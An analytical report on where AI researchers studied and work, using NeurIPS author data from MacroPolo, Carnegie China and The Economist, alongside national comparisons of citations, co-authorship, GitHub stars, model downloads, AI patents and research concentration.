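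## Where NeurIPS authors studied and where they work

Paper counts show where researchers work when they publish but not where they came from, so they do not distinguish a country that trains its own scientists from one that recruits them. One data series covers both for NeurIPS. MacroPolo built it from the 2019 and 2022 conferences, and in September 2026 Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, extended it to the 2025 conference.

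In 2019, about 59% of NeurIPS authors worked in the United States and 11% in China. In 2025, the shares were 34% and 41%. Chinese universities awarded first degrees to 29% of the 2019 authors and 57% of the 2025 authors. The United States still gains far more researchers than it loses, and about two-thirds of the authors who work there took their first degree in another country.

### How the trackers classify a researcher

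MacroPolo recorded the countries of each author's first degree (treated as the country of origin), highest degree, workplace and employer's headquarters. Graduate students count as working at their university. A first-year doctoral student at Tsinghua therefore counts as a researcher who stayed in China, although she has not yet had to decide where to look for a job.

The trackers do not always make clear whether "in the United States" refers to where a researcher works or where the employer is headquartered. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the first edition, uses headquarters in its chart of researchers at American institutions and work location in its chart of where Chinese graduates ended up. Staff at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory are therefore counted under the United States only in the first chart.

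MacroPolo called the NeurIPS authors it studied the "top 20%" of AI researchers, and those who gave talks the "top 2%". These percentages are based on shares of submitted papers, not of researchers. NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and about 26% in 2022. It chose 0.5% for talks in 2019 and nearly 2% in 2022, so the "top 2%" group was much less exclusive in 2022, and changes in its make-up between the two years are hard to interpret.

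MacroPolo's study of NeurIPS 2018 started from surnames, and about 88% of the authors with Chinese surnames were of Chinese origin. Counting surnames alone would have overstated the Chinese total by about 14%, because people with Chinese surnames also grow up in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and California. The method also misses people of Chinese origin whose surnames are not recognisably Chinese. Where MacroPolo could find an author's high school, it used that instead of the university to determine origin, which helps with people who left China at eighteen. It also dropped some authors at Chinese institutions because it could not find their first degree.

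### Three samples

| Conference | Authors in the sample | How the analysts chose and classified them |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | 675 | All authors of 175 random papers, looked up by hand |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 867 | All authors of 186 random papers, looked up by hand |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 10,280 | 40% of all authors, classified with AI tools |

MacroPolo gives a margin of error of seven percentage points for 2022. The margin would be about three points for 867 people chosen independently and about seven for 186, so MacroPolo presumably based it on the number of papers. That is sensible because co-authors often share an employer and tend to resemble each other. Sampling whole papers also gives a person with five papers five chances of selection, so the early samples lean towards prolific authors.

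The exact size of the 2025 sample comes from *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma, one of the two people who ran the new study. A random sample that large would have a margin of error below one percentage point, so other kinds of error matter more.

The data came from OpenReview, the NeurIPS submission site, where researchers fill in their own career histories. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that AI coding tools helped process the histories and people checked the results. Self-reported histories remove the guesswork about names, but software can still mistake a master's degree for a first degree, or place a graduate of New York University's Shanghai campus in New York.

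How the sample was selected may matter more. The study covers only people with a full history, from first degree to current employer. Professors may be less likely than doctoral students to list their first degree. If the sample leans towards younger authors, it probably leans towards China as well, because China's growth at the conference is recent.

The Economist estimates that 37% of researchers at the same conference work at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones, a ratio close to that of Carnegie's 41% and 34%. The two studies differ more on origin, with The Economist reporting that 51% started out in China and Carnegie 57%. A sample of 600 papers has a margin of error of about four points, so Carnegie's figure for Chinese origin may be somewhat high.

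### From 2019 to 2025

The table combines the three editions. The workplace figures for 2022 are from Carnegie. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives them to one decimal place, as 46.4% for the United States and 27.1% for China.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authors: first degree in China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| All authors: first degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 13% |
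| All authors: working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| All authors: working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree: working in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |
| Authors working in the United States: first degree in China | 27% | 38% | about 42% |

Published versions of the 2022 figures differ. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, put the American workplace share at 42% and the Chinese share at 28%, and Carnegie's later study has 46% for Chinese origin where MacroPolo had 47%. The workplace difference may come from counting by headquarters rather than location, which would raise the American share and lower the Chinese one, but that is only a guess. The differences are within the 2022 sample's margin of error and much smaller than the changes since.

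China's share of the workforce grew because more authors had studied in China and a larger share of them stayed to work there. In 2022, about 46% of authors had studied in China and 57% of that group worked there (China's retention rate), so Chinese-origin researchers working in China made up about 26% of all authors. In 2025, the figures were 57% and 69%, which gives 39%. If only one of the two had risen, the 2025 result would have been about 32% in either case, so the two increases contributed almost equally.

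The number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States may have grown even as their share fell. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and 5,823 across all tracks in 2025. If the number of authors grew in proportion, about 60% more of them worked in the United States in 2025 than in 2022, while the number working in China more than tripled.

Each edition of the series samples a new set of authors, although the Carnegie Endowment calls it a longitudinal study. It can therefore show changes in the population but can't follow individuals. People who move to a company that publishes nothing disappear from the series, which probably lowers the American figures more than the Chinese ones.

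### Origin plus net flow

The figures for origin and workplace fit together in a simple identity:

people working in a country = people with a first degree from it + arrivals − departures

Counting arrivals minus departures, Carnegie reports a net loss of 1,729 researchers for China (16.8% of the 10,280 authors) and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States (20.9%). Subtracting 16.8 points from China's 57% share by origin gives 40.2%, and adding 20.9 points to the American 13% gives 33.9%. Both results are within half a point of the published workplace shares, and rounding accounts for the difference. The study's totals are therefore consistent with each other, but this check cannot detect researchers whom the software put in the wrong country.

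Adding the retention rates, 69% for China and 89% for the United States, makes it possible to estimate arrivals and departures separately.

| Authors in the 2025 sample | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree there | 5,903 | 1,371 |
| Of these, now work elsewhere | −1,830 | −151 |
| Came from elsewhere | +101 | +2,296 |
| Work there now | 4,174 | 3,516 |

Only the net flows are Carnegie's own numbers. The others follow from rounded percentages and could be off by about thirty people.

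About 2,296 of the 3,516 authors working in the United States, or 65%, earned their first degree abroad. The share was 69% in 2019 and 63% in 2022, so American dependence on people educated elsewhere has hardly changed. In China, only roughly 100 of 4,174 researchers, or between 2% and 3%, have a foreign first degree, and some of them are probably Chinese people who returned after college abroad.

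In 2020 MacroPolo used the same kind of arithmetic to calculate that if every researcher of Chinese origin in the United States had returned to China, the American lead over China would have shrunk by two-thirds but not disappeared. On the 2025 figures, the same change would move about 1,480 people and leave the United States with 20% of the authors and China with 55%.

Carnegie's "flow" figures compare where researchers took their first degree with where they work now. The net gain of 2,145 researchers it reports for the United States "in 2025" is therefore not one year's immigration, and includes a professor who arrived in 1988 as well as a student who arrived last autumn. The figure covers only the authors in the sample. If the rest of the conference were similar, the net gain among all 25,677 authors would be about 5,400.

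A net gain of this kind would stay large for years after researchers stopped arriving, because those who came earlier would still be publishing.

### The 46-to-1 and 30-to-1 ratios

Carnegie also reports that in 2022 there were 46 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every researcher of American origin in China. By 2025 the ratio had fallen to 30 to 1, which Carnegie presents as a sign that the exchange has become less one-sided.

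The 2022 ratio of 46 to 1 seems to be based on only three American graduates working in China. If 42% of the 867 authors worked in the United States and 38% of those had a Chinese first degree, there were about 138 Chinese-origin researchers there, or 46 for each of the three Americans. With four American graduates in China the ratio would have been about 35 to 1, and with two it would have been 69 to 1.

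The 2025 ratio is more reliable, based on about 1,480 people compared with about 49, but chance could easily have put it anywhere from the low twenties to about forty. The fall from 46 to 30 is therefore not evidence of a change, although the exchange may well have become more balanced.

The definition of origin is also least reliable for this small group, because it counts Chinese people who went to college in the United States and then returned as Americans who moved to China. A few dozen such people would be enough to account for the whole group, and their moves would not show whether Americans are willing to work there.

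The 30-to-1 ratio partly reflects the sizes of the two groups, since the sample has more than four times as many people with first degrees from China as from the United States. About 25% of the Chinese group work in the United States, and between 3% and 4% of the American group work in China, so a Chinese graduate is about seven times as likely to work in the other country.

### Who stayed and who went home

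The 2019 sample included 100 researchers who had a first degree from China and studied or worked at an institution headquartered in the United States. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries.

Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts. More than half of the 41 worked for one of seven large technology firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Of the ten who left, five became professors at leading Chinese universities, two founded companies and two took senior roles at large technology companies. The best known of the ten is Yang Zhilin, who graduated from Tsinghua in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models.

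With a sample of 100 people, the margin of error on the 87% is about seven points. The study assigns people to countries by their employer's headquarters, so a few of the 87 may have worked for an American company's laboratory in Asia and never lived in the United States.

The 87% is consistent with earlier results. In the 2019 sample, 88% of Chinese researchers who finished graduate school in the United States stayed to work there, and 10% went back to China. The share who stayed was 78% in 2018, but that was 11 of only 14 people.

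People who had already settled in the United States thus mostly remained, while the share of Chinese-origin authors who work there fell from 56% in 2019 to about 25% in 2025. The simplest explanation is that a smaller proportion now go there in the first place, as Sheehan and Zhuang suspect, though they call the evidence limited. However, *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), from the University of Virginia institute NSDPI, reports that fewer researchers are staying in the United States after their training. Both findings could be right, because the 100 were already publishing at NeurIPS in 2019, and students who arrived later may have made different choices.

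The Hoover Institution studied the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's main papers and found affiliations for 271 of them. Of those, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Depending on the careers of the other 85, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%. The upper end seems more likely, because someone with no traceable affiliation is more likely to be a young engineer who has published little than a former Stanford postdoc.

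Eighty of the authors had held an American affiliation at some point. They were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most are now in China. Of the researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The Hoover Institution concludes that American institutions "train researchers who leave".

The careers of DeepSeek's authors can't be used to estimate how often Chinese graduates leave the United States. These authors worked with a Chinese company, so most of them were bound to be in China, whatever Chinese graduates in the United States usually choose. A study of Google's authors would find that nearly all the Chinese graduates among them had stayed. An estimate has to start with everyone who was in the United States, as Sheehan and Zhuang's did. They found that one in ten left over six years. The Hoover study is better evidence for its other conclusion,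 that a Chinese company can build leading models with a team whose members mostly never worked or studied abroad.

Some news reports confuse the two groups. Fortune (2025) wrote that Chinese researchers made up nearly a third of "the world's 100 top AI scientists" and that 87% of those researchers had stayed in the United States. Chinese researchers made up nearly a third of all 675 authors in the 2019 sample. The 100 scientists were an unranked group, all of Chinese origin.

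### Talent figures that leave out China

Stanford's AI Index reports that the United States has more AI talent than any other country and that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Both claims seem to conflict with Carnegie's results. They use data that leave out China, from Zeki, a British company that identifies people from their papers, datasets and models. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany.

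Other counts suggest that China would come first if Zeki included it. Digital Science, a company that sells research data, counts about 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Its definition must be much narrower than Zeki's, since its American total is a sixteenth of the size. Carnegie's ratio of China to the United States is much closer to even, at 41 to 34. If that ratio held for Zeki's broad group, China would have about 260,000 people, 40,000 more than the United States. This estimate is rough because leading conference authors may be distributed differently from everyone who has released a dataset.

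The size of Zeki's pool also depends on the edition. Zeki Research (2024) said its data covered 140,000 top AI scientists and engineers. A year later its report covered about 800,000 people in 115 countries, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025). Zeki must have widened its definition or its sources, because the number of top researchers could not have grown that much in a year.

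The 89% is a fall in the net flow. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web page for this part of the index, describes it as a fall in the number of people moving to the United States, but the chart below that description shows arrivals minus departures. The chart's twelve-month average peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. The percentages imply that it was about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024.

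A net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals change little. If 1,000 people arrive each month and 764 leave, the net gain is 236. If arrivals then fall 10% to 900 and departures rise to 874, the net gain falls 89% to 26. Arrivals in Zeki's data may have fallen much more than 10%, but the published chart doesn't show whether they did.

Zeki's omission of China is a further problem because the largest movement in the Carnegie data is between China and the United States. A researcher who leaves Seattle for Beijing goes to a country that Zeki does not track, and one who moves from Beijing to Seattle was not in its data before arriving. How Zeki treats these moves could change the net flow substantially.

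The net flow is small compared with the number of people already in the country. If 26.0 is a monthly figure, as the twelve-month average suggests, the United States gained about 310 people in a year, or 0.14% of its 220,520. Even the 2022 peak comes to less than 2% a year. A sharp fall in the net flow would therefore take years to erase the American lead over the other countries in Zeki's data.

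### "Half of AI researchers are Chinese"

The claim that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese is based on real figures, most often the 47% in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). That was the share of NeurIPS 2022 authors with a first degree from China. Only 27% or 28% of the same sample worked there. The Economist's figure of 51% for 2025 has revived the claim, but it also describes where people started. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* was careful to say that half of the presenting researchers "began their careers in China".

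Whether the saying is true depends on what "Chinese" means. If it means having earned a first degree in China, the saying is true of authors at NeurIPS, one selective conference, and was an understatement by 2025 if Carnegie's 57% is right. If it means working in China, the saying has never been true in this series, though the share has risen to 41%. Nobody knows whether it is true by nationality, because none of these studies recorded it. The saying may or may not hold for AI researchers in general, most of whom never publish at NeurIPS.

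In July 2026 two charts circulated together on Chinese social media as proof that China had overtaken the United States in AI. One showed where the first authors of NeurIPS papers work, and the other showed the 47% figure. 虎嗅网's *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026) pointed out that the second chart describes where people went to university, many of whom do not work in China.

MacroPolo reported that 42% of top researchers in 2022 were "foreign nationals" working in another country, although it had recorded their degrees, not their nationalities. Zhang (2025), on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, wrote that "Chinese nationals" made up 38% of researchers in the "top 20% of U.S. AI institutions". The 38% is the share with a Chinese first degree, and some of those people have been American citizens for decades. The top 20% refers to the researchers, not the institutions.

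The evidence for individual companies is thinner. After OpenAI introduced an image model on a livestream in April 2026, social-media users remarked that at least half of the young researchers of Asian descent beside its chief executive, Sam Altman, were ethnic Chinese. They were judging by faces and names, which don't show where someone was born or studied. According to a leaked list, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. The Economist found that 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university.

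## Citations, joint papers and downloads by country

The ranking of countries by authorship does not always hold for citations, joint papers, GitHub stars and model downloads. China has the largest share of citations to AI papers, but the United States has far more GitHub stars and more citations to its AI patents. The two countries were nearly level in downloads of recent open models in mid-2025.

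### Home bias

Home bias is the tendency to cite work from one's own country more than its share of the literature would predict. The domestic share of a country's citations does not measure it, because a country with many researchers would supply many of its own citations even if everyone chose references at random. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, therefore subtract the share that the country's size would predict:

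- Observed share = citations to the country's papers by its own authors / all citations to the country's papers
- Expected share = the country's papers / the world's papers
- Home bias = observed share − expected share

Dividing the observed share by the expected share gives a ratio, which is 1 for a country with no home bias.

Suppose a country publishes 20% of the world's papers, and those papers have 1,000 citations, 500 of them from its own authors. The observed domestic share of citations is 50% and the expected share is 20%, so the home bias is 30 percentage points and the ratio of observed to expected is 2.5. Qiu and colleagues correct the count by reducing the 500 domestic citations to the expected 200 and keeping all 500 foreign ones, which leaves 700. This correction always lowers the total by a percentage equal to the home bias, in this case 30%.

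They applied this to 3.75 million articles published from 2000 to 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals across 20 fields of natural science, engineering and medicine. The articles had about 202 million citations in the Web of Science. The expected shares, ratios and corrected totals in the table follow from their published figures.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Observed domestic share of citations | 57.2% | 37.1% |
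| Expected domestic share | 14.9% | 21.2% |
| Home bias | 42.3 points | 15.9 points |
| Observed share / expected share | 3.8 | 1.75 |
| Citations, 2000–2021 | 16.9 million | 81 million |
| Citations after correction | about 9.8 million | about 68 million |

China's home bias was the largest of any major country, well ahead of Iran and India at 23.2 points each, and it was the largest in 18 of the 20 fields. Correcting for this bias moves China from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany, and from 14th to 20th in citations per article.

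The gap remained when Qiu and colleagues controlled for distance and language. In trade, by contrast, China's home bias is among the lowest. Qiu's team suspects that Chinese researchers cite colleagues and influential scientists who may later judge their grants and promotions, but did not test this. It found that, in countries with a strong home bias, domestic citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from a paper on the same topic as the one cited, which suggests that some are courtesies.

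The corrected total estimates how many citations a country's papers would receive if its own authors cited them no more often than expected from their numbers. It doesn't remove all of the bias, since the remaining 200 domestic citations in the example are still 29% of 700. Reducing that share to 20% would leave 625 citations in total, and the same stricter rule would give China about 8.5 million.

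The correction may also be unfair to China, because the observed share of citations from home depends partly on how often foreigners cite Chinese papers. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) distinguishes the home reference rate (the share of a country's references that go to its own papers) from the home citing rate (the share of a country's citations that come from home). Suppose 400 of every 1,000 references by Chinese authors are to Chinese papers, a home reference rate of 40%. If foreigners also cite Chinese papers 400 times, the home citing rate is 50%. If foreigners cite them only 100 times, it is 80%, although Chinese authors cite Chinese papers as often as before.

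Qiu and colleagues use the home citing rate, so foreign neglect of Chinese work increases their measure of China's home bias. Foreigners do seem to neglect it. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) estimates each country's preference for citing others and finds that the rest of the world's preference for Chinese work has improved but is still negative. Chinese authors are far more inclined to cite American research than Americans are to cite Chinese research. If foreigners overlook good Chinese papers, a count that discounts domestic citations and keeps foreign ones will undervalue those papers.

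The trend is also disputed. Qiu and colleagues found that China's home bias rose steadily from 28.5 points for articles published in 2000, while other countries' biases hardly changed. The title of a 2026 paper, *China's Shrinking Home Bias*, indicates the opposite. Its method is meant to separate a real preference for Chinese work from the mechanical effect of China's growing output, so the two studies may measure different things.

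### Correcting the AI citation shares

According to the AI Index, China had 20.6% of citations to AI papers in 2024 and the United States had 12.6%. Correcting for home bias, the tendency of countries to cite their own papers disproportionately, with the estimates in *Paper tiger?* gives 11.9% and 10.6%, which cuts China's lead from eight points to about one. But those estimates cover journals in all the sciences over two decades, when China's share of the world's papers was much smaller. If each country is instead expected to cite its own papers in proportion to its current share of AI papers with a known country (29% for China and 12% for the United States), the corrected figures are 14.8% and 9.4%. China probably stays ahead of the United States after correction, by between one and five points. Europe, with 19.5% before correction, might be ahead of both.

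Both calculations assume that AI authors cite domestic work about as often as other scientists do. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) gives this some support. Chinese AI papers got at least half their citations from China, while American AI papers got less than half theirs from the United States.

The pattern was different at NeurIPS, according to *One Venue, Two Conferences* (2022), which examined the papers that NeurIPS authors cite.

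| Papers from | Share of citations by Chinese authors | Share of citations by American authors |
|---|---|---|
| China | 21% | 9% |
| United States | 34% | 41% |

Chinese authors were more than twice as likely as Americans to cite Chinese papers, but they still cited American papers more often than Chinese ones. Much of the earlier work worth citing was American because American institutions had led the field for decades.

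The dataset is unrepresentative. It has six times as many Chinese papers as European ones, although in 2019 Britain alone had more first authors at NeurIPS than China. The program that assigned papers to regions probably missed most European institutions. Comparing Chinese and American authors with each other is safer than comparing either group with the dataset's overall shares, because both groups could cite the same earlier papers.

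### Joint Chinese-American papers

Researchers in China and the United States wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in the decade to early 2025, more than any other pair of countries. The figure comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory and appears in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). The two countries produce the most AI research, so they would have many joint papers even if their researchers had no particular preference for working together. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* finds that this preference is close to zero across the sciences and has declined since 2015.

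WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* reports that 141 of 5,290 NeurIPS papers in 2025 (2.7%) had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) in 2024. The difference is small enough to be chance. The reporter, Will Knight, used a script written by Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to search each paper's author field for these institutions, then checked as many of the results as he could by hand.

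The script probably missed many joint papers. By full counting, American institutions were on about 2,450 papers at NeurIPS 2025 and Chinese institutions on about 2,370. If only 141 papers had both, about 4,680 had at least one. Based on The Economist's shares, only about 3,630 had a first author in either country. The other 1,050 would have to be led from elsewhere with an American or Chinese co-author, and would make up nearly two-thirds of all papers led from other countries.

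That seems too high. If the true proportion were 40%, there would be more than 500 joint papers, or about a tenth of the conference. This check is rough because the two sources may treat authors with several affiliations differently. But Knight's search also found the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in only 292 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, which suggests that it missed a lot. The similarity between the 2024 and 2025 figures is more credible than the figures themselves, provided the script missed about the same proportion in both years.

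WIRED also found that Meta's Llama was a key part of 106 papers with Chinese authors, and that Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with American authors.

*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) finds that the two countries' joint papers have more impact than the papers they produce separately. Home bias may account for part of the difference, because a joint paper has a home audience in both countries.

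### Who leads the joint teams

In *Shifting power asymmetries in scientific teams reveal China's rising leadership*, Wu, Esposito and Evans (2025) studied who leads Chinese-American teams across the sciences. The share of team leaders at Chinese institutions rose from 30% in 2010 to 45% in 2023.

The preprint *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (Wu, Esposito and Evans, 2024) uses a model to predict who led each paper, because few papers include that information. The researchers trained the model on 83,877 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* in which the authors had declared their contributions. People who conceived, designed, supervised or wrote up a study count as leaders, and people who collected data or performed experiments count as supporters. The model uses nine features, such as career length and how many of the paper's references the author had cited before,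 to estimate the probability that each author was a leader. Anyone with a probability above 0.65 counts as one.

In tests on papers outside its training data, about three in ten of the people the model classified as leaders were actually supporters (precision 0.69), and it missed about three in ten of the leaders (recall 0.71). The misclassified supporters probably inflate China's share of the leaders, since China supplies a larger proportion of the supporters on these teams than of the leaders.

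Wu and colleagues extend the trend in a straight line and predict that China will have half the leaders of Chinese-American teams by 2027 or 2028, and half the leaders of such teams in AI before 2030. They also calculate a "lead premium", a country's share of the leaders minus its share of the supporters. On this measure they do not expect China to match the United States until after 2087. A forecast that far ahead, based on about a dozen years of data, mainly shows that the gap is closing slowly.

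The study covers only journal articles by authors at universities, research institutes and think tanks in exactly two regions, and its China figures exclude Hong Kong. Its AI results therefore leave out NeurIPS papers and company laboratories.

It also defines leadership differently from first-author counting. If a student at Tsinghua does the experiments for a professor at Stanford, first-author counting usually credits China, but the model would probably identify the professor as the leader and credit the United States. That may be why most first authors on joint NeurIPS papers seem to be in China, while most leaders of joint teams are still in the United States.

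### Stars and downloads

American AI projects on GitHub had 30.0 million stars by 2025, according to Stanford HAI. European projects had 13.0 million, Chinese projects 9.0 million, Indian projects 2.5 million and projects from the rest of the world 15.3 million. The American share of the total was 43% and the Chinese share 13%.

These totals go back to 2011, when the United States had nearly 80% of the AI projects with at least ten stars. By 2025 it had 31.7% of them and China had 11.0%. Cumulative stars favour the country that started first, so the American share of new stars may be lower than 43%.

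Stanford HAI used to locate programmers by internet address, but many in China connect through virtual private networks (VPNs) that make them appear to be elsewhere. For China and Hong Kong, it now uses the location given in programmers' profiles. The count covers where projects come from but not where the people who starred them live, so it can't show how much of the American lead comes from Americans favoring American projects.

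Download counts for open models need more cleaning, because software fetches some old models automatically. One popular program downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its tests run. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. They also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic downloads eventually outnumber real ones and better or more efficient versions usually come out within a year.

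| Location of the developer | June 2020 to August 2025 | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated user | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| Britain | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |

Before late 2022, the United States had over 60% of model downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, China had 17% of downloads, 1.3 percentage points more than the United States. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team accounted for about 14 of China's 17 points.

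More than half of recent downloads (57.6%) are not attributed to any country. "Unaffiliated users" are people who publish models under their own accounts. The "international or online" category covers organisations that do not belong to any one country. The largest of these organisations, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of recent downloads and repackages other developers' models to run more efficiently.

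Researchers can credit downloads of a repackaged model to whoever repackaged it or to the original developer. When someone downloads lmstudio-community's version of a Qwen model, the table credits the online group. In some of their other analyses, Longpre and colleagues instead credit the original developer, in this case Alibaba, so the download would count for China. The online group's downloads are more than ten times the gap between China and the United States. Crediting the original developers could therefore put the United States back in front if most of those downloads were of models that began as American ones, but would make China's lead much larger if most began as Chinese ones.

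Stanford HAI also publishes download shares by country, but it takes them from the same dataset and counts only the 200 most popular models each week, so its chart is not independent evidence of the shift.

### Patent citations

Patents cite earlier patents much as papers cite earlier papers. Stanford HAI reports that American patents received 51.9% of citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents 29.8%. It contrasts the American figure with the country's 12.1% share of AI patents granted in 2024, when China had 74.2%. On the face of it, American AI patents are on average more than four times as influential as AI patents worldwide.

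The comparison exaggerates the difference because the citations cover fifteen years and the grants only one. Suppose the United States gets 400 of the world's 1,000 AI patents in 2015 and 1,200 of 10,000 in 2024, and every patent receives one citation a year. By the end of 2024, the 2015 patents have 9,000 citations, 3,600 of them to American patents, while the 2024 patents have had no time to receive any. The United States then has 40% of the citations and 12% of the latest grants, although its patents are no more influential than other countries' patents.

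Timing cannot explain the whole American lead. If all patents of the same age were cited equally often, a country's share of citations could not exceed its highest share of grants in any year. The United States' share of grants peaked at 42.8% in 2015, nine percentage points below the country's share of citations. Ten years after publication, 19% of American AI patents have no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. Some of the American lead could still be home bias, which Stanford HAI finds in every country's patent citations.

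Counts of AI patents depend on who classifies them. Fang, Gu, Yan and Zhu (2026), summarised in Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, found that the US patent office's AI dataset contains less than 40% of the true AI patents. Their replacement, a language model trained on human-labelled patents, finds 91%. By their count, China issued 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States 48,197, a ratio of nearly four to one. Stanford HAI's ratio for 2024 is about six to one, but its worldwide total for that year, 131,121, is smaller than Fang and colleagues' 2023 figure for China alone.

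The two sources also disagree about which country's patents cite the other's more. Stanford HAI writes that American filings often cite Chinese patents and that Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Stanford SCCEI reports that Chinese AI inventors cite American patents more intensively than American inventors cite Chinese ones. The disagreement could come from comparing raw totals with rates adjusted for the number of patents, or one source may have misread the direction of the citations. SCCEI's account is more plausible because it matches research papers, where Chinese authors cite American work much more than Americans cite Chinese work.

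## Countries other than the United States and China

Researchers in 45 other countries were first authors on 31% of the papers at NeurIPS 2025. South Korea had the largest share among them, at 4.2%. The United States dominated the conference alone in the 2010s and now shares that position with China. Most of the other countries publish far more papers there than they did ten years ago, but their combined share has shrunk.

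### Measuring concentration

Economists use the Herfindahl index to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Applied to research, it is the sum of the squares of the countries' shares, and its inverse is the effective number of countries:

- Herfindahl index = Σ (country's share of the papers)²
- Effective number of countries = 1 / Herfindahl index

If four countries each write a quarter of the papers, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and its inverse, the effective number of countries, is 4. If one of the four writes 97% and the others 1% each, the index is 0.94 and the effective number is 1.06. *Behind Recommender Systems* (2023) uses the inverse index to compare successive editions of a conference on recommender systems, software that suggests films or products.

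The table applies the index to The Economist's count of first authors at NeurIPS 2025.

| Country | First authors | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,152 | 37.3% | 0.1394 |
| United States | 1,810 | 31.4% | 0.0986 |
| South Korea | 244 | 4.2% | 0.0018 |
| Britain | 230 | 4.0% | 0.0016 |
| Germany | 210 | 3.6% | 0.0013 |
| Singapore | 157 | 2.7% | 0.0007 |
| 41 others and unknown | 960 | 16.7% | 0.0022 |
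| Total | 5,763 | 100% | 0.246 |

The effective number of countries at NeurIPS is 1 / 0.246, or 4.1. Its first authors work in 47 countries, but they are about as concentrated as if they were split equally among four.

China and the United States account for 69% of the papers but 97% of the index, so changes among smaller countries hardly affect it. Counting the 20 European Union members on the list as one country, with 550 papers, lowers the effective number of countries only from 4.1 to 4.0.

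Other measures give small countries more weight. The Shannon index is −Σ s ln(s), where s is a country's share. Raising e to that power gives another effective number of countries, 7.3 for NeurIPS 2025. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if every country has the same output to 1 if a single country has it all. For NeurIPS 2025, the coefficient is 0.86 among the 47 countries on the list, but 0.97 after adding the roughly 150 countries that led no papers. Adding those countries doesn't change the Herfindahl index, because a country with no papers adds zero.

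No full list of first authors exists for earlier years. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2020 Venue Overview* and its pages for other years give authorships for only the eight leading countries. Cutting the 2025 first-author list to eight countries would lower its effective number of countries from 4.1 to 3.2, so the figures below can be compared with each other but not with the 4.1.

| Year | Effective number among the eight | Share of the two largest | Share of the six other than the United States and China |
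|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.3 | 75% | 29% |
| 2019 | 2.7 | 72% | 28% |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 72% | 28% |
| 2025 | 3.0 | 81% | 19% |

The effective number rose because China grew large enough to balance the United States. The two largest countries had a bigger share in 2025 than in 2016, while the share of the other six fell by a third, so the rise is not evidence that AI research spread. Countries outside the top eight may have gained some of the share those six lost.

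### Who gained and who slipped

MUFG's reprint of a chart from The Economist ranks countries by first authors in 2016 and 2025, using authorship data from Paper Copilot. Where a country was outside the top eight, the table gives the eighth country's number as an upper limit.

| Country | First-author rank, 2016 | First-author rank, 2025 | Authorships, 2016 | Authorships, 2020 | Authorships, 2025 |
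|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | below 10th | 3rd | 36 or fewer | 200 | 1,120 |
| Britain | 2nd | 4th | 166 | 658 | 1,044 |
| Germany | 6th | 5th | 52 | 216 | 924 |
| Singapore | below 10th | 6th | 36 or fewer | 200 or fewer | 777 |
| Canada | 5th | 7th | 63 | 355 | 743 |
| Switzerland | 7th | 8th | 50 | 233 | 455 or fewer |
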